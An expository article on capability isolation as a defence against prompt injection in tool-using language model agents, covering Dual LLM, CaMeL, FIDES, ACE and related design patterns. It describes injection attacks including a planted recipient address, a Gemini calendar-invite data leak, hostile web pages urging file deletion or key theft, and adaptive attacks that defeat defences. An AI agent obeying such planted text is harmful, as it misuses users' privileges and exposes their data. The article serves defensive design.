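# Capability isolation in tool-using language model agents

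## How an agent's privileges get misused

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets the model request outside actions, such as reading a file or sending an email. Agents usually act with their user's privileges. They also read text that other people wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages, and shared documents. An outsider who can place text where an agent will read it may therefore be able to make the agent misuse the user's privileges or send private data where it doesn't belong.

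Capability isolation is a family of safeguards against this misuse, built into the ordinary software around the model. The safeguards limit which text can influence which action and which data can reach which recipient, and these limits should hold even when an attacker deceives the model. Most of the underlying ideas come from operating-system security of the 1970s and 1980s.

### The agent loop

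An agent acts on the outside world only through tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how the model receives a set of tool definitions and emits a structured request, which a host program executes. The host then returns the result, which can affect the model's next output. When an agent sends an email, for example, the model writes text that the host treats as a command, and the host, not the model, contacts the mail server.

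Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a small office task that makes a good test case. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. Suppose that an outsider can edit the notes file. The loop then runs like this:

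1. The host assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a call to a file-reading tool, with the notes file as the argument.
3. The host runs the call and appends the contents of the notes to the input, after everything already there.
4. The model runs again on the longer input and outputs a call that fetches the document named in the notes.
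5. The host appends that result too. The model now requests an email to the address it found in the notes, with the document attached, and the host sends it.

From step 3 onwards, the outsider's text sits in the same sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and produces) as the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data the agent reads to make the agent act on the attacker's instructions. The outsider could add an instruction to mail the salary file to a second address, or could replace Bob's address with another one. Replacing the address is worse because the edit contains no instruction, and an agent that copies the new address faithfully has done exactly what the user asked.

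### No boundary in the token stream

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" for its likeness to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which give the database engine the command and the values separately, so it can never interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the likeness misleads people because a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A developer can wrap the notes in tags and tell the model to treat them as data, but the tags and the instruction are more tokens in the same stream, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training.

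How well a given model separates the two is something one can measure. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction and a piece of data, and define its separation score as

$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here *s* is the task, *d* the data, *x* a short probe that reads like an instruction, and 𝒟 a measure of how much two output distributions differ. The formula compares the model's output when the probe is in the data with its output when the probe is in the instruction. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero. In one test item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and a probe inside the paragraph asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains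 the word "murder", the model has followed the probe when it should have treated it only as data.

None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested separated instructions from data well, though those models are now more than two years old. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the model by rotating the internal vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word enters the model differently as data and as instruction. This improved separation scores even without safety training. That is real progress on the average case, but the score is an expectation over a distribution of probes, and an attacker searches for a single string that works rather than drawing from that distribution.

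### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a much older problem similar to the one with Bob's document. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give a compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff had given it a licence to write to files in that directory. SYSX also contained the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, destroying the billing information.

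Hardy finds that none of the obvious fixes works. The compiler cannot refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to name such files. Checking for the billing file by name would miss other sensitive files, including ones added later. Hardy argues that the problem arises because the compiler has authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence from the system, and no way to specify which it is using for which file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the idea did not generalise.

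Security engineers call this arrangement ambient authority. A program names a resource, and the system automatically applies whatever permissions the program has. Access-control lists normally work this way. Each resource has a list of who may do what with it, and the operating system checks that list when a program asks for the resource by name. A capability is instead held by the program, and is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to pass, and typing the file's name does not grant access to it.

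Agents today mostly run on ambient authority. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three software kits for building agents. By default all three restrict which tools the model can request. None of them checks by default whether the particular values in a request are permitted. In a demonstration on a mock payments system, LangChain's normal dispatch carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, since the tool existed and the account number was well formed. (Mellafe Zuvic scripted the model's output for this demonstration, so it is evidence about the framework and not about how often models make such requests.)

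Writers disagree somewhat on what makes an agent a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a compact version: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) is stricter. Let **R** be the set of pairs in which a party may access a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

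In the example given, an employee with no right to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, provides it. The remedy is to make the agent act only with the user's permissions. But this definition does not cover the Bob scenario, where the user has every right to read the document and to email it. The person without rights is the outsider who edited the notes, whom the definition leaves out. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, comes closer to describing the problem. With an agent, the doubt is over what the principal intended, rather than over which principal the deputy serves, as in the classical cases.

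Capabilities carry over to agents less neatly than the compiler story suggests. If the user picks Bob from an address book, the host can give the agent a capability to write to Bob and to nobody else, and no sentence in the notes can conjure up a second one. In the example, though, the user told the agent to look the address up, so the choice of recipient itself passes through a file that the outsider controls. There is a further difference. A compiler with two capabilities uses each one where its programmer wrote that it should. A model with two capabilities selects between them on the strength of the whole token stream, planted text included. Capabilities put a ceiling on what an injection can reach; they do not ensure that the agent uses the right one. (The designers of CaMeL, a system that attaches a record of sources and permitted readers to every value, call that record a capability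 too. The sense is related but different.)

Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) identifies broad or long-lived permissions as worsening the confused deputy problem in agents, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends access that is "narrow, temporary, auditable, and revocable" and that follows the user's current goal. For Bob's document, this would mean permission to read the notes, read one file and send one message. An injected request for the salary file would then fail, but the swapped address would still work because that attack needs the same permissions as the task. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges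 drop to those of a party when it processes that party's information. The agent would then lose the right to send the document as soon as it read the notes, which would protect the document but also prevent Bob from receiving it.

### Misuse without leakage, leakage without misuse

An agent misuses its privileges when it takes an action, or fills in an action's arguments, in a way that nobody with the authority to decide had chosen. This is a failure of integrity. Cross-context leakage is a failure of confidentiality, in which data from one context reaches somebody in another who should not have it. A context is a setting with its own participants and rules for information, such as an app, a task or a conversation.

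The redirected payout is purely misuse, because it moves money without revealing a secret. Zverev and colleagues describe a milder case with no attacker. They set up Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, as a simulated email client and told it to summarise messages but never act on requests inside them. One message, a friendly note about a team event, asked its reader to send back an email with the subject "Confirm", and the model did so. Daniel, who wrote the message, was addressing a colleague and was not trying to manipulate the software.

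The salary query leaks information without any planted text or altered record, but the formal definition still classes it as a confused deputy because it involves the agent's excess authority. A variation on the running example gives a purer case of leakage. The user asks for a covering note to go with Bob's document, and the model, which has also read the notes of a personnel meeting, mentions that Bob's contract is up for review. The recipient and the tool call are both correct and nobody attacked anything, but Bob has read something from a context he did not belong to. A safeguard that checks only for outside influence on the agent's actions would let this email through.

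Real attacks often combine integrity and confidentiality failures. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a flaw that Miggo Security found in Google's assistant. The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the target later asked Gemini an ordinary question about the week's schedule, Gemini read the invitation, created a new calendar event containing a summary of the target's private meetings, and returned a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event. Creating the unrequested event was the integrity failure, and including the summary in it was the confidentiality failure. The flaw had been fixed by the time of the report.

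According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), researchers at Google and the security firm Forcepoint found public web pages with hidden instructions telling AI agents to delete the user's files, hand over API keys (passwords for software services) or make a PayPal payment with all the details supplied. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many of the non-malicious injections were pranks, and neither team found evidence of a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

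### Whom the designers trust

Designers of capability isolation usually trust the user, the tool descriptions, the host software and the planner, which is the model that decides which tools to call. They distrust some of the tool results, so somebody has to decide which ones are untrusted, such as shared notes but not the user's own address book. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool is often both a protected target and an untrusted source, with the email inbox as the clearest example.

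In Mellafe Zuvic's phrase, the adversary "controls content, not code". An attacker can write a web page, an email or a support ticket, but cannot alter the tools or the rules that govern them. Trusting the planner means assuming that nobody has tampered with the model and that it plans reasonably while it reads trusted text. It does not mean assuming that the model can resist an injection. Mellafe Zuvic drops both assumptions and treats the model as untrusted throughout, so a secretly poisoned model and an honest model under injection look the same to whatever checks the tool call.

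Several dangers fall outside these assumptions. The employee who asks for salaries is a dishonest or careless user, and a system that trusts its user needs ordinary access control to stop that request. *LLM agents security duality* also reports attacks in which someone inserts or alters a tool's documentation to steer the agent towards a malicious resource.

### Why put the safeguard outside the model

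One could instead train the model to ignore planted instructions, or put a detector in front of it. The best evidence against relying on either is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). Most of these defences had reported attack success close to zero, but the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which an automated search tries a piece of text and uses the defended system's response to write a better one. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

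Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two prompt-based methods, one that marks off trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, let through as few as 1% of standard attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through over 90% of adaptive attacks, and PIGuard, the most resistant, let through 71%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

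One of the successful injections helps explain why detectors struggle. It was a bland note saying that a new company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. Nothing in the wording is suspicious. Whether the agent should obey depends on who wrote the note, which a detector can't determine from the wording.

The study has limits. The search attack on the detectors used their confidence scores, which an attacker on the open web would seldom have. Breaking twelve defences does not prove that every similar defence can be broken. None of the twelve is a capability-isolation design, so the study supports that approach only by weakening the case for the alternative. Five of its authors also worked on CaMeL, which is a capability-isolation design.

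Defenders of model-level protection rightly point out that it keeps improving. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", and David C agrees that marking data as data makes attacks harder. Newer models are also much more robust than those of 2025. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports one test in which attacks on the model without added safeguards succeeded 3.70% of the time, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds, from the same card, that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. These are strong results, though from the developer's own tests, and an eightfold drop in the success rate makes attacks much less profitable.

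But attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 63% for *p* = 1% and *n* = 100. Real attempts are not independent. According to figures VentureBeat took from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the cumulative rate would have reached 99% after 24, so attacks evidently keep failing for a long time in some situations. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, which suggests that a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to another.

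Model-level training makes injections succeed less often, and a deterministic check in the host limits what a successful injection can do, so there is little reason to forgo either defence. Persuasive wording has no effect on the check, because the check does not depend on what the text means. David C recommends putting design effort into such checks, arguing that without them, an attacker who controls the model effectively has direct access to its tools.

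A check outside the model is not enough by itself, though. In a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security described injections that allow-lists had made easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. A rule that merely permits the agent to send email would leave Bob's document exposed in the same way. A useful check must consider where the recipient's address came from, and the main designs do this differently. Dual LLM keeps untrusted text away from the planner, and CaMeL also tracks the origin of every value that reaches a tool.

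## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Dual LLM, the oldest of the main designs, divides the agent's work between two models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model that acts as the planner and takes its instructions from the user. A second, quarantined model has no tools and reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider may have written. Willison assumes that this model could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is an ordinary program with no language model, sits between the two. It runs the tools and stores their results under names, and the planner works only with those names.

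Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller does so, without showing the planner the text.
3. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the answer as VAR2 and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
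5. The planner asks the controller to show the user a sentence ending in VAR2, and the controller fills in the words on the screen.

If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the order may well affect the quarantined model's output, but the model can only write text into VAR2. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner sees only variable names. When the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output exactly matches one of them and then pass it to the planner.

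### What follows from the separation

The security argument has three premises:

1. The planner reads only trusted text.
2. A model that reads untrusted text cannot call tools.
3. That model's output reaches the planner only as a name, or after ordinary code has checked it against a short list of permitted values.

Therefore, injected text cannot choose a tool call. This argument does not assume that any model resists manipulation. The conclusion holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model, so an adaptive search for a more persuasive injection gives the attacker no new tool calls.

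The premises can fail in practice. A user who pastes text from a hostile web page into the request gives that text directly to the planner. A programming mistake can also let a summary through, which particularly worries Willison because every added feature is another chance to make that mistake. An injection may also survive in the new wording when a summary is itself summarised. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it is complex and would give users a worse experience.

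The conclusion also covers only tool calls, but the user's actions can leak data too. In one attack that Willison imagines, the quarantined model encodes the private text in its prompt as a block of seemingly meaningless characters and tells the user to paste the block into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey. Pasting it sends the data to the website without any harmful tool call from the planner. Links and images need similar care, because merely displaying an image from an attacker's address can send data to that address.

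Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, distinguish two properties. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot corrupt the arguments of those calls or the values that the conditions test. The term usually also covers keeping private data from unauthorised readers. Dual LLM guarantees control-flow integrity but not data-flow security, because the quarantined model produces values that later become arguments.

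### The substituted address

For the request about Bob's document, a planner might produce the following plan:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
name    = quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

An outsider who edits the notes cannot add a line to this plan. An instruction to delete files or send a second email has no effect because the planner never reads it and the quarantined model cannot carry it out. But the outsider can still redirect the document, because the quarantined model takes `address` from the notes and the plan's last line sends the document there. They can replace Bob's address in the notes or add an instruction that makes the quarantined model report a false one. Checking the format doesn't help, because the attacker's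 address is also a valid email address. CaMeL's designers identified this flaw, and Willison acknowledged that it was new to him.

The document's name comes from the same file. An outsider who controls both values can therefore make the agent fetch the salary file and mail it to a stranger, even though the controller executes the plan exactly as written.

How much an attacker gains depends on which tool-call arguments the user has already specified. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to "my boss John Doe". The plan contains the boss's address before the agent opens the calendar, so text planted in a calendar entry can change the content of the message but not its recipient.

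Fixing the recipient is not always enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss an assistant that replies to an email using information from the user's other recent messages. If an attacker sent the email, the attacker is the correct recipient of the reply. The quarantined model that drafts the reply can read the user's private messages, and a hidden instruction could make it encode details from them in invisible characters. Preventing this requires control over which data may go to which person, which CaMeL's value tags provide.

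### A whole program or one step at a time

Willison's planner requests one action, receives notice that the result is ready, and then requests the next. CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before any tool runs, and an interpreter executes it without calling the planner again.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a precise version of the step-by-step form and build their system, FIDES, on it. When a tool returns a value, the software creates a new name, stores the value under that name in memory the model cannot see, and adds only the name to the conversation. When the model later uses the name as an argument, the software passes the stored value to the tool.

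A planner that writes a complete program before the run gets no information from the run. A step-by-step planner gets confirmation that each call has returned, and perhaps a little information about the shape of the result. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, each untrusted field of each email gets its own name, so the planner can count the returned emails even though it can't read their subjects.

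When every tool result is hidden from the planner, a planner that writes a complete program in advance can do more than one that chooses calls step by step, because the step-by-step planner has no results to adapt to. Take a request to read the last three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. A program can handle this with an ordinary `if` statement. The quarantined model returns yes or no, and the interpreter tests the answer, which the planner never receives. A step-by-step planner needs the answer to choose the next call, so Costa and colleagues have the quarantined model return a Boolean (true or false) and let the planner read that one value. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date and the participants, and the software passes them to the calendar tool without showing them to the planner.

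One bit of untrusted information has now reached the planner. Costa and colleagues think a Boolean on its own is unlikely to lead to an injection, and it is hard to see how one could carry an instruction. An outsider can still decide which value it takes. Anyone who sends the user a plausible meeting request can make an event appear, and this is equally true of the program with the `if` statement. (Foerster and colleagues call the harmful version of this branch steering.)

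Other tasks need no such glimpse of the data. Costa and colleagues call a task *t* data-independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \big([\![t]\!]\,d\big)_{|\neg \mathsf{Query}} \neq \varnothing$$

Here *D* is the set of possible states of the user's data, and ⟦*t*⟧*d* is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are in state *d*. The subscript removes queries to the model, leaving the tool calls and the final response. The intersection is non-empty when at least one sequence works whatever the data contain. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague meets this condition because the planner can pass their contents by name. Sending a summary of them written by the quarantined model also meets it. The meeting request is data-dependent because some inboxes require an event and others don't.

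A yes-or-no answer is enough for the meeting task, but not for every data-dependent task. If the user tells the agent to complete today's items in a to-do app, the items determine which tools it needs. A planner that cannot read the list cannot choose the actions, in either form of planning. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of strict separation, though they find that many tasks that seem to require constant observation are predictable enough to plan ahead.

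Planning ahead means writing steps for situations that may not arise. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. For an agent that clicks through real desktop software, their improved planner wrote programs that averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches. Roughly half of the steps in these longer programs were fallbacks that did not run on a given occasion, such as what to do if a cookie banner covers the page.

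The step-by-step form still used far more tokens because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every turn. In the desktop tests, it added 29.6 times the tokens of an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for the complete program. The gap would presumably be smaller for short office tasks. A complete program also lets a person or other software inspect every planned action before the first one runs.

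### Six patterns and the freedoms they remove

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise from these designs. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can reliably guarantee this, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs, each of which restricts what the agent can do.

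| Pattern | What the agent can no longer do | A task it can still do | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Read the results of its actions | Direct a customer to the password settings | Nothing, if it sits in tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | Choose new actions after reading data | Send today's schedule to a named boss | The body of the email |
| Map-reduce | Read several documents together | Find this month's invoices and send them to accounting | Whether its own file counts as an invoice |
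| Dual LLM | Let the planner read the data | Find an address in a text and write to it | The address |
| Code-then-execute | Depart from a program written in advance | Reformat the schedule, then send it | The reformatted text |
| Context-minimization | Consult the user's prompt while writing the answer | Look up current car offers for a customer | The database query |

Map-reduce is a special case of Dual LLM in which a separate quarantined model reads each document and returns a very simple answer, such as yes or no. Code-then-execute, the pattern that CaMeL follows, combines Dual LLM with planning in advance. Plan-then-execute is less strict than these patterns because the agent that made the plan then reads the tool results. Text planted in those results cannot add a tool to the plan, but it can influence any argument that the plan left open.

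Another of their cases shows the practical difference. An assistant has to find all the tax-related PDFs on a computer and move them into one folder. With free access to the command line, it could do the job, but a hostile file could make it run any command. An action-selector would be safe, but developers would have to write the commands beforehand, and the assistant would lose most of the fuzzy searching that makes a language model useful here. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant might commit to two harmless-looking commands, `find` and `mv`, which locate and move files. A planted instruction could still make it use them to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

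Map-reduce does better. A separate model answers only yes or no to whether each file concerns tax, and the controller moves the files that got a yes. A hostile file can end up in the wrong folder, but it cannot affect how the assistant treats any other file. This method works only for tasks that break down into one simple question per file.

Much therefore depends on how simple the answers are. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model read the outside documentation and convert it into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with a limit on name length such as 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, is less sure, and gives the example of a function named `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`.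 The name alludes to a command that deletes whole directories, and it is 29 characters long. Nobody has shown that it would fool a planner, but it passes the length check and still conveys a readable suggestion. Limiting answers to short strings therefore makes an injection less likely to succeed, but doesn't provide the guarantee that a Boolean does.

Context-minimization addresses a different threat, a hostile prompt from the user. In the car example, a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's prompt before the model writes its reply, so the demand for a discount can't shape the wording. But the prompt can still shape the query. In a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets, this pattern can ensure that every passage shown is genuine, but a user could still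 persuade the model to leave out the warnings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to combine patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### Planning without seeing the tools

Even a planner that reads no emails or web pages usually reads descriptions of its tools. Trusting these descriptions is reasonable when one company writes all the tools, but much less so when users install apps from strangers. *ACE* (Li, Mallick et al., 2025) demonstrates the problem on IsolateGPT, which runs each app in isolation. In the demonstration, a user with two fare apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, asks for the fare for a trip. QuickRide's developer has added an instruction to the app's description telling the planner to leave out MetroHail. The planner complies, and the user sees only QuickRide's fare.

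ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) removes app descriptions from the planner's input. The abstract planner receives the user's query but no information about the installed apps. It invents the apps the task needs, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types, and writes a program that calls them in a restricted form of Python. For a request to load a file and summarise it, the program calls an imaginary `DocumentLoader` and passes the result to an imaginary `TextSummarizer`. This program fixes the order of the calls, so no installed app's description can alter it.

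A concrete planner then looks for installed apps to fill these roles. It discards apps whose descriptions are too dissimilar, and a language model compares the remaining installed apps with the imaginary ones, one pair at a time. This model reads descriptions that an attacker may have written, but because it judges each pair separately, QuickRide's description doesn't affect whether MetroHail qualifies.

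When several combinations of apps would work, ACE prefers one whose permissions are a strict subset of another's. For example, it chooses a plan that needs only network and file access over one that also needs control of the system. If neither set contains the other, ACE chooses at random. An attacker could exploit this rule with an app that requests very few permissions, but the app would then run in a container with only those permissions. ACE also checks the finished plan for forbidden flows of private data before running anything.

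Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which one app's output contains instructions to call a second, malicious app. ACE never called the malicious app. Its design never puts an app's output into a language model's prompt, so this result is expected and mainly confirms that the software works as intended. In its best configuration, with models from 2024 and early 2025, ACE completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. The main difficulty was planning for unknown tools. In about 18% of cases, ACE failed to match the imaginary app to the installed one that the task needed.

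Under ACE, if the concrete planner selects QuickRide, the app can still return a false fare, and the program will display it. ACE also handles only a single request at a time, and Li and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. A user who saw two fares and replied "book the cheaper one" would be referring to results that the planner never received.

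## Tagging each value with its sources and permitted readers

Under Dual LLM, an outsider who edits the meeting notes can redirect Bob's document because the controller keeps no record of where the address came from. CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), a system from Google DeepMind, keeps that record. Each value in a CaMeL program has tags that list its sources and the people who may read it. Before a tool call, ordinary code checks the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

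### The parts of CaMeL

CaMeL's planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, reports that the restrictions exclude arbitrary `while` loops. Plans also cannot define their own functions (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026). They therefore consist mainly of assignments, tool calls, `if` statements and simple loops.

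CaMeL runs this program in its own interpreter instead of Python's, parsing it into a tree and executing one node at a time. Because the interpreter performs every operation itself, it can record which variables were used to compute each new one.

To extract something from a text, the program calls the quarantined model like a function, supplying a question, the text and the type of answer required. For an email address, the type might be `EmailStr`, which accepts only well-formed addresses. As in Dual LLM, the planner never receives the answer. Willison points out that this also helps privacy, because the company that runs the planner receives the user's request but none of the emails or files. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer.

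The interpreter also makes the tool calls. Before each call, it runs a policy, a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags. The policy returns a decision to allow or deny the call, along with a reason. For example, one of CaMeL's policies for a simulated bank lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

Tags on a tool's output can depend on the data it returns. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose permitted readers may be the user and the invitees. The event's description may count as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if somebody else did.

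### Bob's document, line by line

Suppose that three people can open the shared notes file: the user, Bob, and Mallory, an outsider. Bob wants a copy of a quarterly report that the user, Bob and a colleague named Carol may read. The planner writes a program like the one for Dual LLM, but now states the type of each answer:

```
1  notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
2  name    = quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, type=str)
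3  address = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, type=EmailStr)
4  doc     = fetch_document(name)
5  send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

Each of the first four lines creates one variable. The earlier variables keep their tags, so after line 3, for example, the interpreter holds the tags in the first three rows:

| After line | New variable | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
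| 1 | `notes` | user's request, notes file | user, Bob, Mallory |
| 2 | `name` | user's request, notes file | user, Bob, Mallory |
| 3 | `address` | user's request, notes file | user, Bob, Mallory |
| 4 | `doc` | user's request, notes file, document store | user, Bob |

The user's request appears in every row because the planner took the file name and the questions from it. The notes file is a source of `doc` because the notes determined which document the tool fetched. Carol may read the report, but she isn't a permitted reader of `doc`. Giving her this copy would reveal what Bob asked for in notes she can't open.

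Line 5 creates no variable, but it triggers the policy for sending email. A simple policy could look like this, with `<=` meaning "is a subset of":

```
TRUSTED = {"user's request", "contacts"}

def send_email_policy(to, attachment):
    if not sources(to) <= TRUSTED:
        return Denied("The address comes from an untrusted source.")
    if to not in readers(attachment):
        return Denied("The recipient may not read the attachment.")
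    return Allowed()
```

With the address from the notes file, the policy denies the call. If the user had instead asked the agent to take Bob's address from the contacts, line 3 would be `address = find_contact("Bob")`. The sources of `address` would then be the user's request and the contacts, and the policy would allow the call. The outcome also depends on what Mallory has changed:

| Address | Document | Sources check | Readers check | Decision |
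|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's, from the notes | Quarterly report | Fails | Passes | Denied |
| Mallory's, planted in the notes | Quarterly report | Fails | Fails | Denied |
| Bob's, from the contacts | Quarterly report | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
| Bob's, from the contacts | Salary file, named by Mallory in the notes | Passes | Fails | Denied |

The policy blocks even Bob's real address when it comes from the notes, since the real and false addresses have the same origin. A developer could relax the rule with a policy Willison describes, which sends the email if the address is already known and trusted and otherwise asks the user for approval. The developer could also remove the sources check. For the quarterly report, the readers check alone would allow Bob's real address and block Mallory's. But if the attachment were public, Mallory could redirect the message to herself and Bob would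 never receive it. A bank transfer may involve no secret, so its policy has to check where the account number came from.

Mallory can still do some harm when the address comes from the contacts. If she replaces the report's name with that of another document Bob may read, both checks pass and Bob receives the wrong file. A stricter policy could refuse any attachment chosen from the notes, but the user asked the agent to choose it that way.

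Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's answer to whether prompt injection is now solved: "No, prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." The reasons given mostly concern the people using the system. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything. In Bob's case, the approval request would look much the same with either address, and one careless click would send the report to Mallory.

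### How tags pass from one value to another

When the interpreter computes a value *v* from inputs *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, it combines their sources *S* and permitted readers *R*:

$$S(v) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} S(u_i) \qquad\qquad R(v) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} R(u_i)$$

For a tool's output, the tool's own source and list of readers count as one more input. The sources accumulate because any input may have influenced the result. The readers can only become fewer, because the result may reveal something about each input, so a person needs permission to read all of them. (These pairs of sets are a simple case of the label lattices used in research on information flow.)

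The same rule applies when the quarantined model produces the value. If the notes were in the prompt, the interpreter counts them as a source of the answer, whether or not the model used them. This is sometimes too strict, but the interpreter cannot determine which parts of the prompt influenced the answer.

The model must not assign the tags. If it did, Mallory could write in the notes that the address came from the user's contacts, and the model might repeat the claim. Tags written into the prompt would be no safer, because the model would read them as more text. Odersky and colleagues argue that this creates a gap in longer conversations, because a value loses its tags once it enters the model's conversation as ordinary language.

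A similar problem arises when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that an agent running under CaMeL can insert a tool's output into the instructions for a second agent. The second agent's planner then treats an outsider's text as though it came from a trusted user. The paper's proposed multi-agent interpreter prevents this by passing such values in a separate argument that the second planner cannot read.

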